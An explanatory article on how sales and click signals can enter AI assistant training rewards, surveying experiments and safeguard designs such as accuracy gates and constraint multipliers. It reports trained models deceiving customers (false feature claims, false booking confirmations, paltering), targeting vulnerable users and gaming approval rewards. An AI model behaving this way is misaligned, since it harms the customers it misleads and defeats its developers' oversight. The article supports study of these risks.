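# Safeguards for using sales and click data in training AI assistants

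## How can a sale become part of an assistant's reward?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models trained to answer questions in conversation. People use them to choose software, plan renovations and compare products, and some of the companies that run them sell advertising next to the answers. These companies can often measure whether a conversation led to a click or a purchase. A *conversion* is a recorded action that an advertiser or seller wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. The *click-through rate* (CTR) is the share of people shown an item who click on it. Both are *commercial outcome signals*, meaning any measurement of clicks, conversions or revenue that could influence how a developer trains a model or which model it chooses.

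Sales and clicks are tempting training data because they cost little to collect and they track income. They do not measure whether an answer was true or whether the buyer needed the product. How much that matters depends on when in training they are used and what other measures are used with them.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then adapt it to conversation in a phase called post-training. One of the main tools they use is reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the core of this method as sampling answers from the model, rating them and optimizing the model on the ratings.

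The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a question about laptops. The model produces several answers, which differ because each word is chosen partly at random. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number, the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with a new prompt. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it acts as a rule for answering prompts. The reward applies to the whole answer. This suits sales data well, because a purchase follows a whole answer and nobody has to work out which sentence caused it.

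The reward is a number that can come from sources such as a *reward model*, a *rubric* or a *judge model*. A reward model is a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It learns from pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. Training usually assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference between the scores the model gives them. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, so an answer might earn two points for naming the product's main drawback. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers, with or without a rubric.

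Nothing in this loop keeps the answers sensible if strange ones happen to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two agree. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The objective's exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer outscores another by d, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e^(d/β), so when β is small, even a slight edge in reward can outweigh the starting probabilities.

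### Adding sales to the score

The simplest way to put a sale into the reward is to add it:

R = quality + λ × conversion

R is the reward for one answer. *Quality* is a score for how good the answer is, from a reward model or a judge. *Conversion* is either 1 if a recorded sale followed and 0 if not, or a predicted probability of a sale. The developer chooses the weight λ (lambda), which sets how much a sale counts relative to quality.

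In an invented example, a user asks whether to replace a slow laptop. One answer recommends a cheap memory upgrade, scores 0.9 for quality and leads to a sale 2% of the time. Another recommends a new laptop, scores 0.7 and leads to a sale 10% of the time. At a rate of λ = 1, the upgrade answer has the higher reward, 0.92 to 0.80. At λ = 3, the laptop answer does, 1.00 to 0.96. The rewards are equal at λ = 2.5, which is the gap in quality (0.2) divided by the gap in conversion (0.08). Above that value, even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. With β = 0.01, the 0.04 margin at λ = 3 multiplies the odds of the laptop answer by about 55.

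Whether a small λ is safe depends on how accurately the grader scores quality. Suppose the grader overlooks most of the second answer's faults and gives it 0.88. The tipping point then drops from 2.5 to 0.25. A developer who had picked λ = 1 as a cautious setting would now be training the model to sell laptops, because the sales pitch scores 0.98 and the better advice still scores 0.92.

### Proxies and overoptimization

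Quality scores are *proxies*, measurable but always imperfect stand-ins for what the designer wants, such as a rating in place of real benefit to the user. Conversion is a loose proxy because people buy things they later regret. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards a higher score. Researchers commonly track it by how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Under enough pressure, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what it stands for.

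The effect is hard to study because nobody can measure true quality directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy and then declined. Larger policies did better overall but overoptimized by about the same amount as smaller ones.

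The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. So the penalty can limit how far a model moves, but in these experiments it did not guide it toward better answers. This fits with what KL measures, which is only how improbable the new answers were under the starting model. Removing a warning about price can therefore add no more to the penalty than removing a greeting.

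*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that a developer can push further before the decline sets in if the proxy was trained on more data. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. For each test prompt, the researchers generated 8,192 answers, drew samples of various sizes from them, and looked up the gold score of the answer the proxy scored highest in each sample. The best achievable gain in gold score grew with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Their theory puts the ceiling on this gain at roughly √(min{log M, K}), where K is the KL distance the developer allows, so K should grow only about as fast as log M.

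√(log M) grows slowly, rising by only about 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The exact curve may differ for a real assistant, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and used a model in place of people throughout.

Sales data brings a further problem that these experiments leave out. Their proxies learned from labels supplied by the gold model, so more data made them match the gold model more closely. More purchase data would instead make a proxy better at predicting purchases. A company with a billion logged clicks could probably optimize an assistant heavily against its click predictor before predicted and actual clicks diverged, but it would still have learned nothing about whether the buyers got good advice.

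### Three routes from a sale to a model

A developer can use sales directly as a reward when training a model. The developer shows the model's answer to a real or simulated customer, records what the customer does, and includes the result in the reward, R. With real customers, this is slow and most answers don't lead to a sale.

A sale can also serve as training data for a reward model. Past sales or clicks show which of two texts did better, and the reward model learns what the more successful texts have in common. It can then score any new answer immediately, including answers to questions where nobody is selling anything, so the kinds of wording that once sold products could be rewarded there too.

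Finally, sales can be the measure by which a developer compares finished versions of a model.

Two large companies have described training language models on click data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, which Meta trained for a feature of its advertising software that rewrites an advertiser's text into several variations. Advertisers had long tested several texts for the same ad while leaving the picture, title and target audience unchanged, so Meta had records in which only the text differed. The team turned these records into pairs, marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. AdLlama was then trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty and a length penalty, with no term for accuracy. The team included the length penalty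 because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

Jiang and colleagues regard the conversion rate as the true goal, but they used click-through rate as a proxy because purchases are so rare that the conversion rate is a much noisier measure. AdLlama's reward is therefore a prediction of clicks, which stand in for purchases, and neither directly measures whether the buyer benefits.

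For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate curated ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% against 3.1%. Given the standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its proposals better. The study measured clicks, not purchases, and AdLlama was trained in a single round on historical data, with no feedback from the ads it later wrote.

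Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, has made predicted clicks part of a model's reward. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that suggests searches on Taobao's homepage before the user types anything, based on a short profile and a history of searches and clicks. The reward for each suggestion is a weighted sum, much like the formula for R. One term is the click probability predicted by Taobao's own ranking model. The others score the suggestion's length and its overlap with a reference search, and separate terms for the whole list penalize repetition and bad formatting. The team scales up the click probabilities because they are tiny, and caps them so that a few extreme predictions cannot destabilize training. Clicks also influenced the model before reinforcement learning, when it learned to imitate example lists that put the search the user had clicked first.

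Every day, Taobao retrains the click predictor on the latest logs, then trains the policy further against the new predictor. This should keep predicted clicks close to real ones, which removes one source of overoptimization, but only for clicks. In a 30-day test on live traffic, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.31% and the value of goods sold by 10.68%. Xu and colleagues give no error ranges, and the test covered the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the click reward's contribution. A separate ten-day test of the daily updates alone found that they raised CTR.

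Neither product is a general assistant. AdLlama writes advertisements, which readers expect to be persuasive, and an advertiser must choose each text before anyone else sees it. AIGQ suggests short search phrases and gives no advice that could be false. The two cases show that companies can train language models on commercial outcome signals at scale and that doing so can pay, but they don't show how the same reward would affect a model that people consult for advice.

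### What OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT

It is harder to establish whether any developer trains a general assistant on conversions. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI commits to *answer independence*, meaning that advertising does not influence the assistant's answers, and says the answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), Asad Awan of OpenAI told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ads run on separate models and code.

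OpenAI certainly has access to the data. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or outcomes. It also describes Pixel and Conversions API, tools through which advertisers report what users do on their sites, as important foundations for measurement and optimization. These statements don't specify whether OpenAI uses clicks or purchases to train the model that writes the answers, or the reward models behind it. Answer independence can be read as ruling that out, but OpenAI has not said so explicitly. The statements are therefore not evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on conversions, and they don't cover other companies' assistants.

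A company that holds such data can use four main safeguards. It can make conversion a secondary objective under a *constraint*, a condition that training must satisfy, such as a minimum accuracy score. It can have a separate system choose sponsored items, so that the model writing the answers has no ad to promote. It can grade answers with *outcome-blind judges*, models that do not see commercial outcome signals and were not trained on them. And it can monitor for *persuasion drift*, a gradual increase across training steps or releases in how strongly the model steers users towards a choice.

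## What do models learn when rewarded for winning customers over?

A sales record shows what someone bought and how much they paid, but not what they believed when they bought it. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether a headset works with their phone, and it does for 40 of them. An assistant that answers correctly might sell 40 headsets, while one that always says yes might sell 100. If the reward is 1 per sale, the first assistant averages 0.4 per customer and the second averages 1.0. The sales data doesn't distinguish the 40 buyers whose headsets work from the 60 who were misled.

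Honest improvements can also raise sales, for example when a clearer explanation helps someone see that a product suits them. A conversion reward is the same for honest and dishonest tactics, so training reinforces whichever the model happens to try and customers accept. Researchers have studied what models learn in practice, mostly by training them on simulated customers' reactions.

### Training on customers' choices

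In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches and chose which one to buy from.

The researchers compared two ways of learning from these choices. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning that preceded it, and discards the other pitch. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. Neither method scores pitches for accuracy. The only safeguard was an instruction to the model to write a pitch that encourages people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

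GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and labeled the pitch deceptive if it would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, a test based on US consumer protection law. This test is vaguer than asking whether each claim matches the description, but its labels agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 pitches. In one example, a model trained with text feedback advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the description never mentioned silicone.

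The paper's best-known result pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, the Llama model won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version. That is 6.3 points above a tie, which is the reported rise in sales, and the share of flagged pitches rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, the model won 55.9% of contests, and the share of flagged pitches rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. El and Zou ran the deception check three times, and in two of those runs the text-feedback model had exactly the same share of flagged pitches as the untrained one.

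The evidence is stronger in a second version of the experiment, which gave the simulated customers demographic profiles instead of personalities. There, text feedback raised Llama's flagged share from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in all three runs. The average flagged share rose in all eight combinations of model, method and customer type, although in four of them the rise was smaller than the variation between runs. After rejection fine-tuning on the original customers, Qwen's flagged share rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its win rate barely changed, which suggests that training can add misleading claims that don't help win customers.

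So the effect was small but fairly consistent, and the instruction to stay true to the description did not prevent it. The gain in persuasiveness also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou did not test whether the pitches misled these people.

### High ratings for bad advice

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to test whether satisfaction ratings, which let an unhappy customer give a low score, are a safer reward than sales. A customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and must choose from three products. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer can't see it and has to rely on the chatbot.

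A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It compared conversations with two shops and picked the one with the more satisfying service. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 of these comparisons, and separately calculated how well each customer had actually done:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the essential feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

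As training went on, ratings rose and this true utility fell. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, Llama-2-7B had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons instead of newly sampled answers, did less damage, with a utility of −0.51.

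In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot recommended a $1,010 model and told the customer that it had 8K, although the table did not specify its resolution. The cheapest television that really had 8K cost $1,438.

A rating given at the end of a chat depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and what the chatbot says shapes that expectation. A sale has the same weakness, because the customer pays based on the same expectation.

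A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the trained Llama-3-8B told customers about the cheapest product. When the table did not specify the feature, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model was not much more confused about the facts than before, but had mostly stopped reporting them.

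Misleading people with true statements also became more damaging after training. The loss of utility associated with this tactic, called *paltering*, nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89. For example, a model might praise a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks, which a grader that only looks for false statements would miss.

### Showing the rater what happened next

Liang and colleagues address this by delaying the rating. After the simulated customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, such as the television arriving without 8K, and the rater then judges the service. The chatbot can still raise false hopes, but it no longer gains from them if the outcome disappoints the customer.

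This raised Llama-2-7B's average utility to 0.18 with both PPO and DPO, while average ratings fell to about 0.4. The researchers also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Both were trained with DPO, the first on immediate ratings and the second with hindsight. Right after the chat, participants rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's average rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of purchases made with the first and 23% with the second.

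The method assumes that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulator treated the chatbot's statements as fact, the false 8K claim would be true in the simulation and earn a good rating. The simulator can be fairly weak, though. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, utility under PPO still reached 0.12.

It also assumes that any harm shows up within the simulated period. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps misjudges the difference in value between two assistants by at most

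γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts, and r_max − r_min is the range of possible rewards per step. A longer period makes the error smaller, but the rater still can't see anything that happens after the period ends. A buyer can notice a missing feature as soon as a television arrives, but it could take decades to find out that a pension plan is poor.

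### Could returns replace sales?

Returns and refunds already give a shop a real-world version of hindsight. For example, the shop could count a sale only if the customer keeps the product for 60 days. In the human study, two chatbots had almost the same immediate ratings but clearly different return rates.

Those buyers knew the truth because the researchers told them. In ordinary life, someone who buys a useless food supplement or overpays may never find out. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when a suitable one costs $1,438 scores only 0.77 on Liang and colleagues' measure, but appears in the shop's data as a sale with no return. Return data also omits people who bought nothing, including anyone the assistant talked out of buying something they needed.

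If returns lower the reward, a model can increase its reward by recommending more suitable products, but also by making returns sound difficult or pushing products that the shop won't take back. This risk is greater if the same assistant also handles complaints.

Returns are also slow, and even rarer than purchases. Meta trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on users' reactions. They warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to model.

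Some researchers are building simulated markets with delayed feedback. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyers can check seller ratings but discover a product's quality only after paying. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) ties a merchant model's sales to its star rating without telling it that false claims lower the rating, so the model has to learn this from the penalty. Ratings still depend on buyers noticing that something is wrong.

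A return is therefore fairly good evidence that a recommendation failed, but a kept purchase is weak evidence that it succeeded. This makes returns more useful as a penalty or a warning sign than as the main training objective.

### Learning whom to mislead

An assistant often knows something about the user, and training can teach it to use that knowledge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before either of the shopping experiments. Over repeated rounds, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk with simulated users, then trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

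In one of the four settings, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The researchers gave these users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favours this because a model that treats everybody alike earns less reward from one group or the other. The result also held when the details did not mention gullibility.

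When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues' countermeasures did not work reliably. Mixing in examples from safety training had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model then steered more users away from booking, a behavior that is harder to detect.

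The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. But their argument depends on only a small minority of users being like this, and a shop's customers surely include some who buy under pressure. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Real users and newer models

Han and colleagues at Meta worked with real users and a larger model, Llama3-70B. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). When hearts had a weight of 0.1, users gave 9.7% more of them in a live test, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness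 score fell by 16%.

At the higher weight, the model also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say it more. Like the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, this shows that the problem also occurs outside simulations. Repeated goodbyes are easy to spot, but a false claim about a product is harder to find in the data because users who believe it react as they would to a true one.

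Newer models can already target vulnerable customers when a company tells them what to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for advice on everyday decisions, then secretly instructed them to promote the option they had not recommended. Fourteen did so, and twelve of them used the customer's distress or money trouble as an argument. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, and the model cited their tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

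To check that the models were targeting particular customers, the researchers compared replies to messages that differed in one sentence. The sales instruction raised the nine open models' share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was not an issue. The exception among the 15 models was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that a sales reward would often only need to strengthen a tactic the model already has.

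*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro often deceived simulated customers when it had an incentive to, even without being told to. Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived them much less when it had only the incentive than when it was told to.

### How realistic are these experiments?

Simulated customers are too easy to sell to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the preceding messages, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared its message with the real one. The simulation was close for people who eventually paid. For those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with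 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not fix this.

El and Zou instructed their simulated customers to buy one of the two products, so none could walk away. Experiments like this may therefore exaggerate how well pressure works on real people. But a company that trains its assistant on simulated customers would make the same error, and the assistant would learn tactics that put real customers off.

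The two shopping experiments also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading assistants, and rewarded only the customer's approval. A larger model might find subtler ways to mislead, or it might stay more honest, as GPT-6.1-sol did under instruction. A company would probably reward accuracy as well, so the harm measured in these experiments is best read as the result of rewarding approval alone.

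## Can training put accuracy first and sales second?

A company that wants both sales and honesty could score each answer's accuracy and give that score priority. But there are several ways to write "priority" as a formula, and some still allow lies.

Suppose a user asks whether a food supplement will help them sleep. An honest answer that explains the evidence is weak scores 0.95 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4% of users buy the supplement. A false answer that calls the supplement proven scores 0.50, and 20% of users buy it. For now, assume that the accuracy scores are always right.

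### Four ways to rank the objectives

The simplest formula is the *weighted sum* from the first section, with accuracy as the measure of quality:

reward = accuracy + λ × conversion

This doesn't put accuracy first, because a large enough gain in sales makes up for any loss of accuracy. The false answer loses 0.45 in accuracy and gains 0.16 in conversion, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 0.45 / 0.16, or about 2.8.

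A *constrained problem* puts a floor, τ (tau), under accuracy:

maximize average conversion, subject to average accuracy ≥ τ

When training sets a minimum accuracy, sales cannot make up for falling below it, but accuracy above it earns no extra reward. The minimum can also apply to each answer separately, which matters a great deal.

A *lexicographic* order works like a dictionary, which looks at the second letter of two words only if their first letters match. Training prefers the more accurate answer, and conversion only breaks ties:

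prefer A to B if accuracy(A) > accuracy(B), or if accuracy(A) = accuracy(B) and conversion(A) > conversion(B)

A *gate* gives the conversion reward only to answers that pass an accuracy check:

reward = accuracy + λ × conversion, if accuracy ≥ τ

reward = accuracy, otherwise

With the gate at 0.90, the false answer scores 0.50 no matter how large λ is, and the honest one always scores more than 0.95. An answer that fails the gate keeps its accuracy score so that training still favors a nearly accurate answer over an outright lie.

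The gate removes the incentive to give false answers, but it doesn't rule them out. With λ = 1 and a KL weight β of 0.1, the honest answer's reward is 0.49 higher, so training multiplies its odds against the false answer by about 134. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would still give the false one about 0.7% of the time.

### How a multiplier enforces an average floor

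Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, and a condition on an average doesn't supply one. The usual solution is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on accuracy that changes during training. The reward becomes

reward = conversion + μ × (accuracy − τ)

After each batch of answers, the training program updates the multiplier μ (mu):

new μ = max(0, old μ + step size × (τ − average accuracy))

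If average accuracy is below the floor, μ rises and accuracy counts for more in the next batch. If it is above the floor, μ falls.

With an accuracy floor of 0.90, a multiplier of 0.30 and a step size of 2, the false answer scores 0.20 + 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.90) = 0.080. The honest answer scores 0.04 + 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.055, so training favors the false one. If 20% of the answers in the next batch are false, average accuracy is 0.86, which is 0.04 below the floor, and the multiplier rises to 0.30 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.38. The honest answer then scores 0.059 and the false one 0.048, so training favors the honest one.

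False answers then become rarer. When they make up about 4% of a batch, average accuracy is 0.93 and the same rule lowers the multiplier to 0.32. That is below the tipping point of 0.356 (0.16 / 0.45), so the false answer scores higher again, and the update gives up the extra accuracy for sales.

### One falsehood in nine conversations

If this process settles down, it does so where average accuracy is exactly 0.90. The honest answer is 0.05 above the floor and each false answer costs 0.45, so the assistant can give the false answer in one conversation in nine. Average conversion is then

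8/9 × 4% + 1/9 × 20% ≈ 5.8%

The assistant meets its accuracy requirement, but nearly four in ten of its sales come from false answers. Its sales are 44% higher than with honest answers alone.

Requiring every answer to score at least 0.90 for accuracy rules out the false answer, and conversion stays at 4%. Maximizing a weighted sum of accuracy and conversion with λ = 1 gives the same result here, so a fixed weight can produce a more honest assistant than a constraint on average accuracy. But a fixed weight doesn't reliably prevent false answers. If a desperate user would buy 60% of the time after hearing the false answer, conversion rises by 0.56, which outweighs the 0.45 loss of accuracy.

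The permitted lies are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. With the multiplier μ, training rewards a lie wherever the gain in conversion exceeds μ times the loss of accuracy, which favors lying to the people who are easiest to sell to. Williams and colleagues saw a model target susceptible users in this way when they were only 2% of users.

Using the whole margin is a general property of such problems. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study a model that should be as helpful as possible while its average harm stays under a limit. They prove that whenever the limit makes a difference, the best policy's average harm equals the limit. The multiplier is a *shadow price*, the reward gained per unit of loosening the limit. In the supplement example it is 0.356, so lowering the floor from 0.90 to 0.89 adds about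 0.36 percentage points of conversion.

Another test of the calculated multiplier used two models with 3 billion parameters, without retraining them. Each model wrote several answers to a question, and the program picked the answer whose helpfulness score minus a multiple of its harm score was highest. Multipliers smaller than the calculated one let average harm exceed the limit, while larger ones kept harm within the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

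### Training also spends the slack in stricter rules

A floor under each answer has slack too. Suppose a third answer is honest about the weak evidence but leaves out a side effect. It scores 0.91 and converts 7% of users. With all three answers available, the rules lead to these results:

| Rule | Answer that training favors | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Honest | 4% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | Omits the side effect | 7% |
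| Average floor of 0.90 | Omits the side effect, with a false answer in 1 of 41 conversations | 7.3% |
| Floor of 0.90 for each answer | Omits the side effect | 7% |
| Gate at 0.90, λ = 2 | Omits the side effect | 7% |
| Lexicographic, exact ties only | Honest | 4% |
| Lexicographic, scores within 0.05 count as ties | Omits the side effect | 7% |

The developer could raise the floor to 0.94, which would exclude the omission. But the best honest answer to a hard question might score only 0.85, so a single floor would be too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones.

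A lexicographic order avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question. However, exact ties almost never happen. If one answer scores 0.951 for accuracy and another 0.949, the first wins regardless of conversion. A company that wants sales to have some effect must count close scores as ties, and training will then favor the less accurate answer within that tolerance whenever it sells more.

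The tolerance also needs a fixed baseline. If each release of an assistant may score 0.02 below the previous one, the score can fall by 0.10 over five releases.

Of these options, a gate on each answer combined with a small λ seems the most practical. The gate removes the reward for the outright lie at any λ, and the small λ limits how much accuracy is traded for sales among answers that pass the gate. In the example, the omission no longer increases the reward once λ is below 1.33.

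### Baidu's ad writer

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has used a related design commercially, in a language model that writes text for its search ads. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) define the model's task as maximizing conversion while meeting minimum levels of quality and diversity. They measure conversion by CTCVR, the share of people shown an ad who click on it and then convert.

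They don't solve that problem directly because they consider it too difficult at this scale. They combine conversion, quality and diversity into one reward, and acknowledge that this softens the original hard constraints. Their training therefore enforced no minimum for any of the three and could trade one against another.

Conversion is the main goal in both versions, which is the reverse of the safeguard. To put sales second, a company would maximize answer quality and use conversion only to choose between answers of nearly equal quality.

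The model is based on Qwen3-8B and writes five texts for each search during training. The conversion score is a prediction from a second model. The quality score covers length, format, relevance, factual correctness and risk, which includes exaggerated or misleading claims. The diversity score penalizes overused phrases. Most scores apply to the whole text, but the penalties for banned words and overused phrases apply to the words that caused them.

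In a live test, the new model's CTCVR was 9.19% higher than that of Baidu's older model. A version that had only learned to imitate selected ads, with a filter for rule violations, gained 5.25%. Compliance also improved, with Baidu's screening system approving 93.98% of the new model's texts, compared with 82.70% for the imitation model and 73.00% for the older one. In 300 blind comparisons, human evaluators preferred the new model's text in 49% of cases and the imitation model's in 9%.

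So a company can raise both conversions and compliance, at least when it starts from a mediocre baseline. But about one text in 17 still failed the screening, and a strict minimum standard would have excluded those texts.

The team also added the rewards one at a time, which gives a clearer view of the conflict between them. *Semantic quality* here means correctness, relevance and low risk. The figures are from step 150 of training:

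| Rewards used | CTCVR | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| + conversion | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full system, with word-level penalties | 0.203% | 0.939 |

The conversion reward more than tripled the click-through conversion rate (CTCVR) but cut semantic quality by a quarter. When the team also rewarded diversity and semantic quality, about three quarters of the CTCVR gain disappeared. Much of the gain had apparently come from repetitive phrases and from text that was wrong, irrelevant or risky.

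In one published example, such checks let through a new ad for a search about correcting short sight. Its headline, aimed at parents, was "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". The older ad was hardly better, since it promoted a 15-minute daily method to try at home. If an assistant used the new headline, it would put pressure on someone who had asked for advice, and the line might still pass an accuracy check.

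### Early experiments with constraints

Researchers first applied constraints to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for reasons unrelated to sales. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop training before a reward became misleading. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

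For each reward, the researchers looked for the level beyond which a separate evaluation score began to fall. They then trained the model to reach those levels while staying as close as possible to the starting model. This gave better evaluation scores than training on a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, and the results held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the levels 10% higher or lower made the results worse. Finding the right levels requires some access to the true objective, and here the evaluation score stood in for it.

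A company could also treat conversion as a target to reach rather than a quantity to maximize. In the supplement example, honest answers alone can meet a target of 4%, so training would have no reason to use the false answers that the accuracy floor still allows. This works only if honest answers can meet the target. If the assistant can give only the honest answer or the false one, a target of 5% would require the false answer in one conversation in 16.

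Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm. Human raters judged the two separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. They first wrote the safety limit as a condition on every answer, then changed it to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

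Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the model more helpful. The multiplier wasn't the only cause, since the researchers also collected new adversarial prompts along the way. But they also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers.

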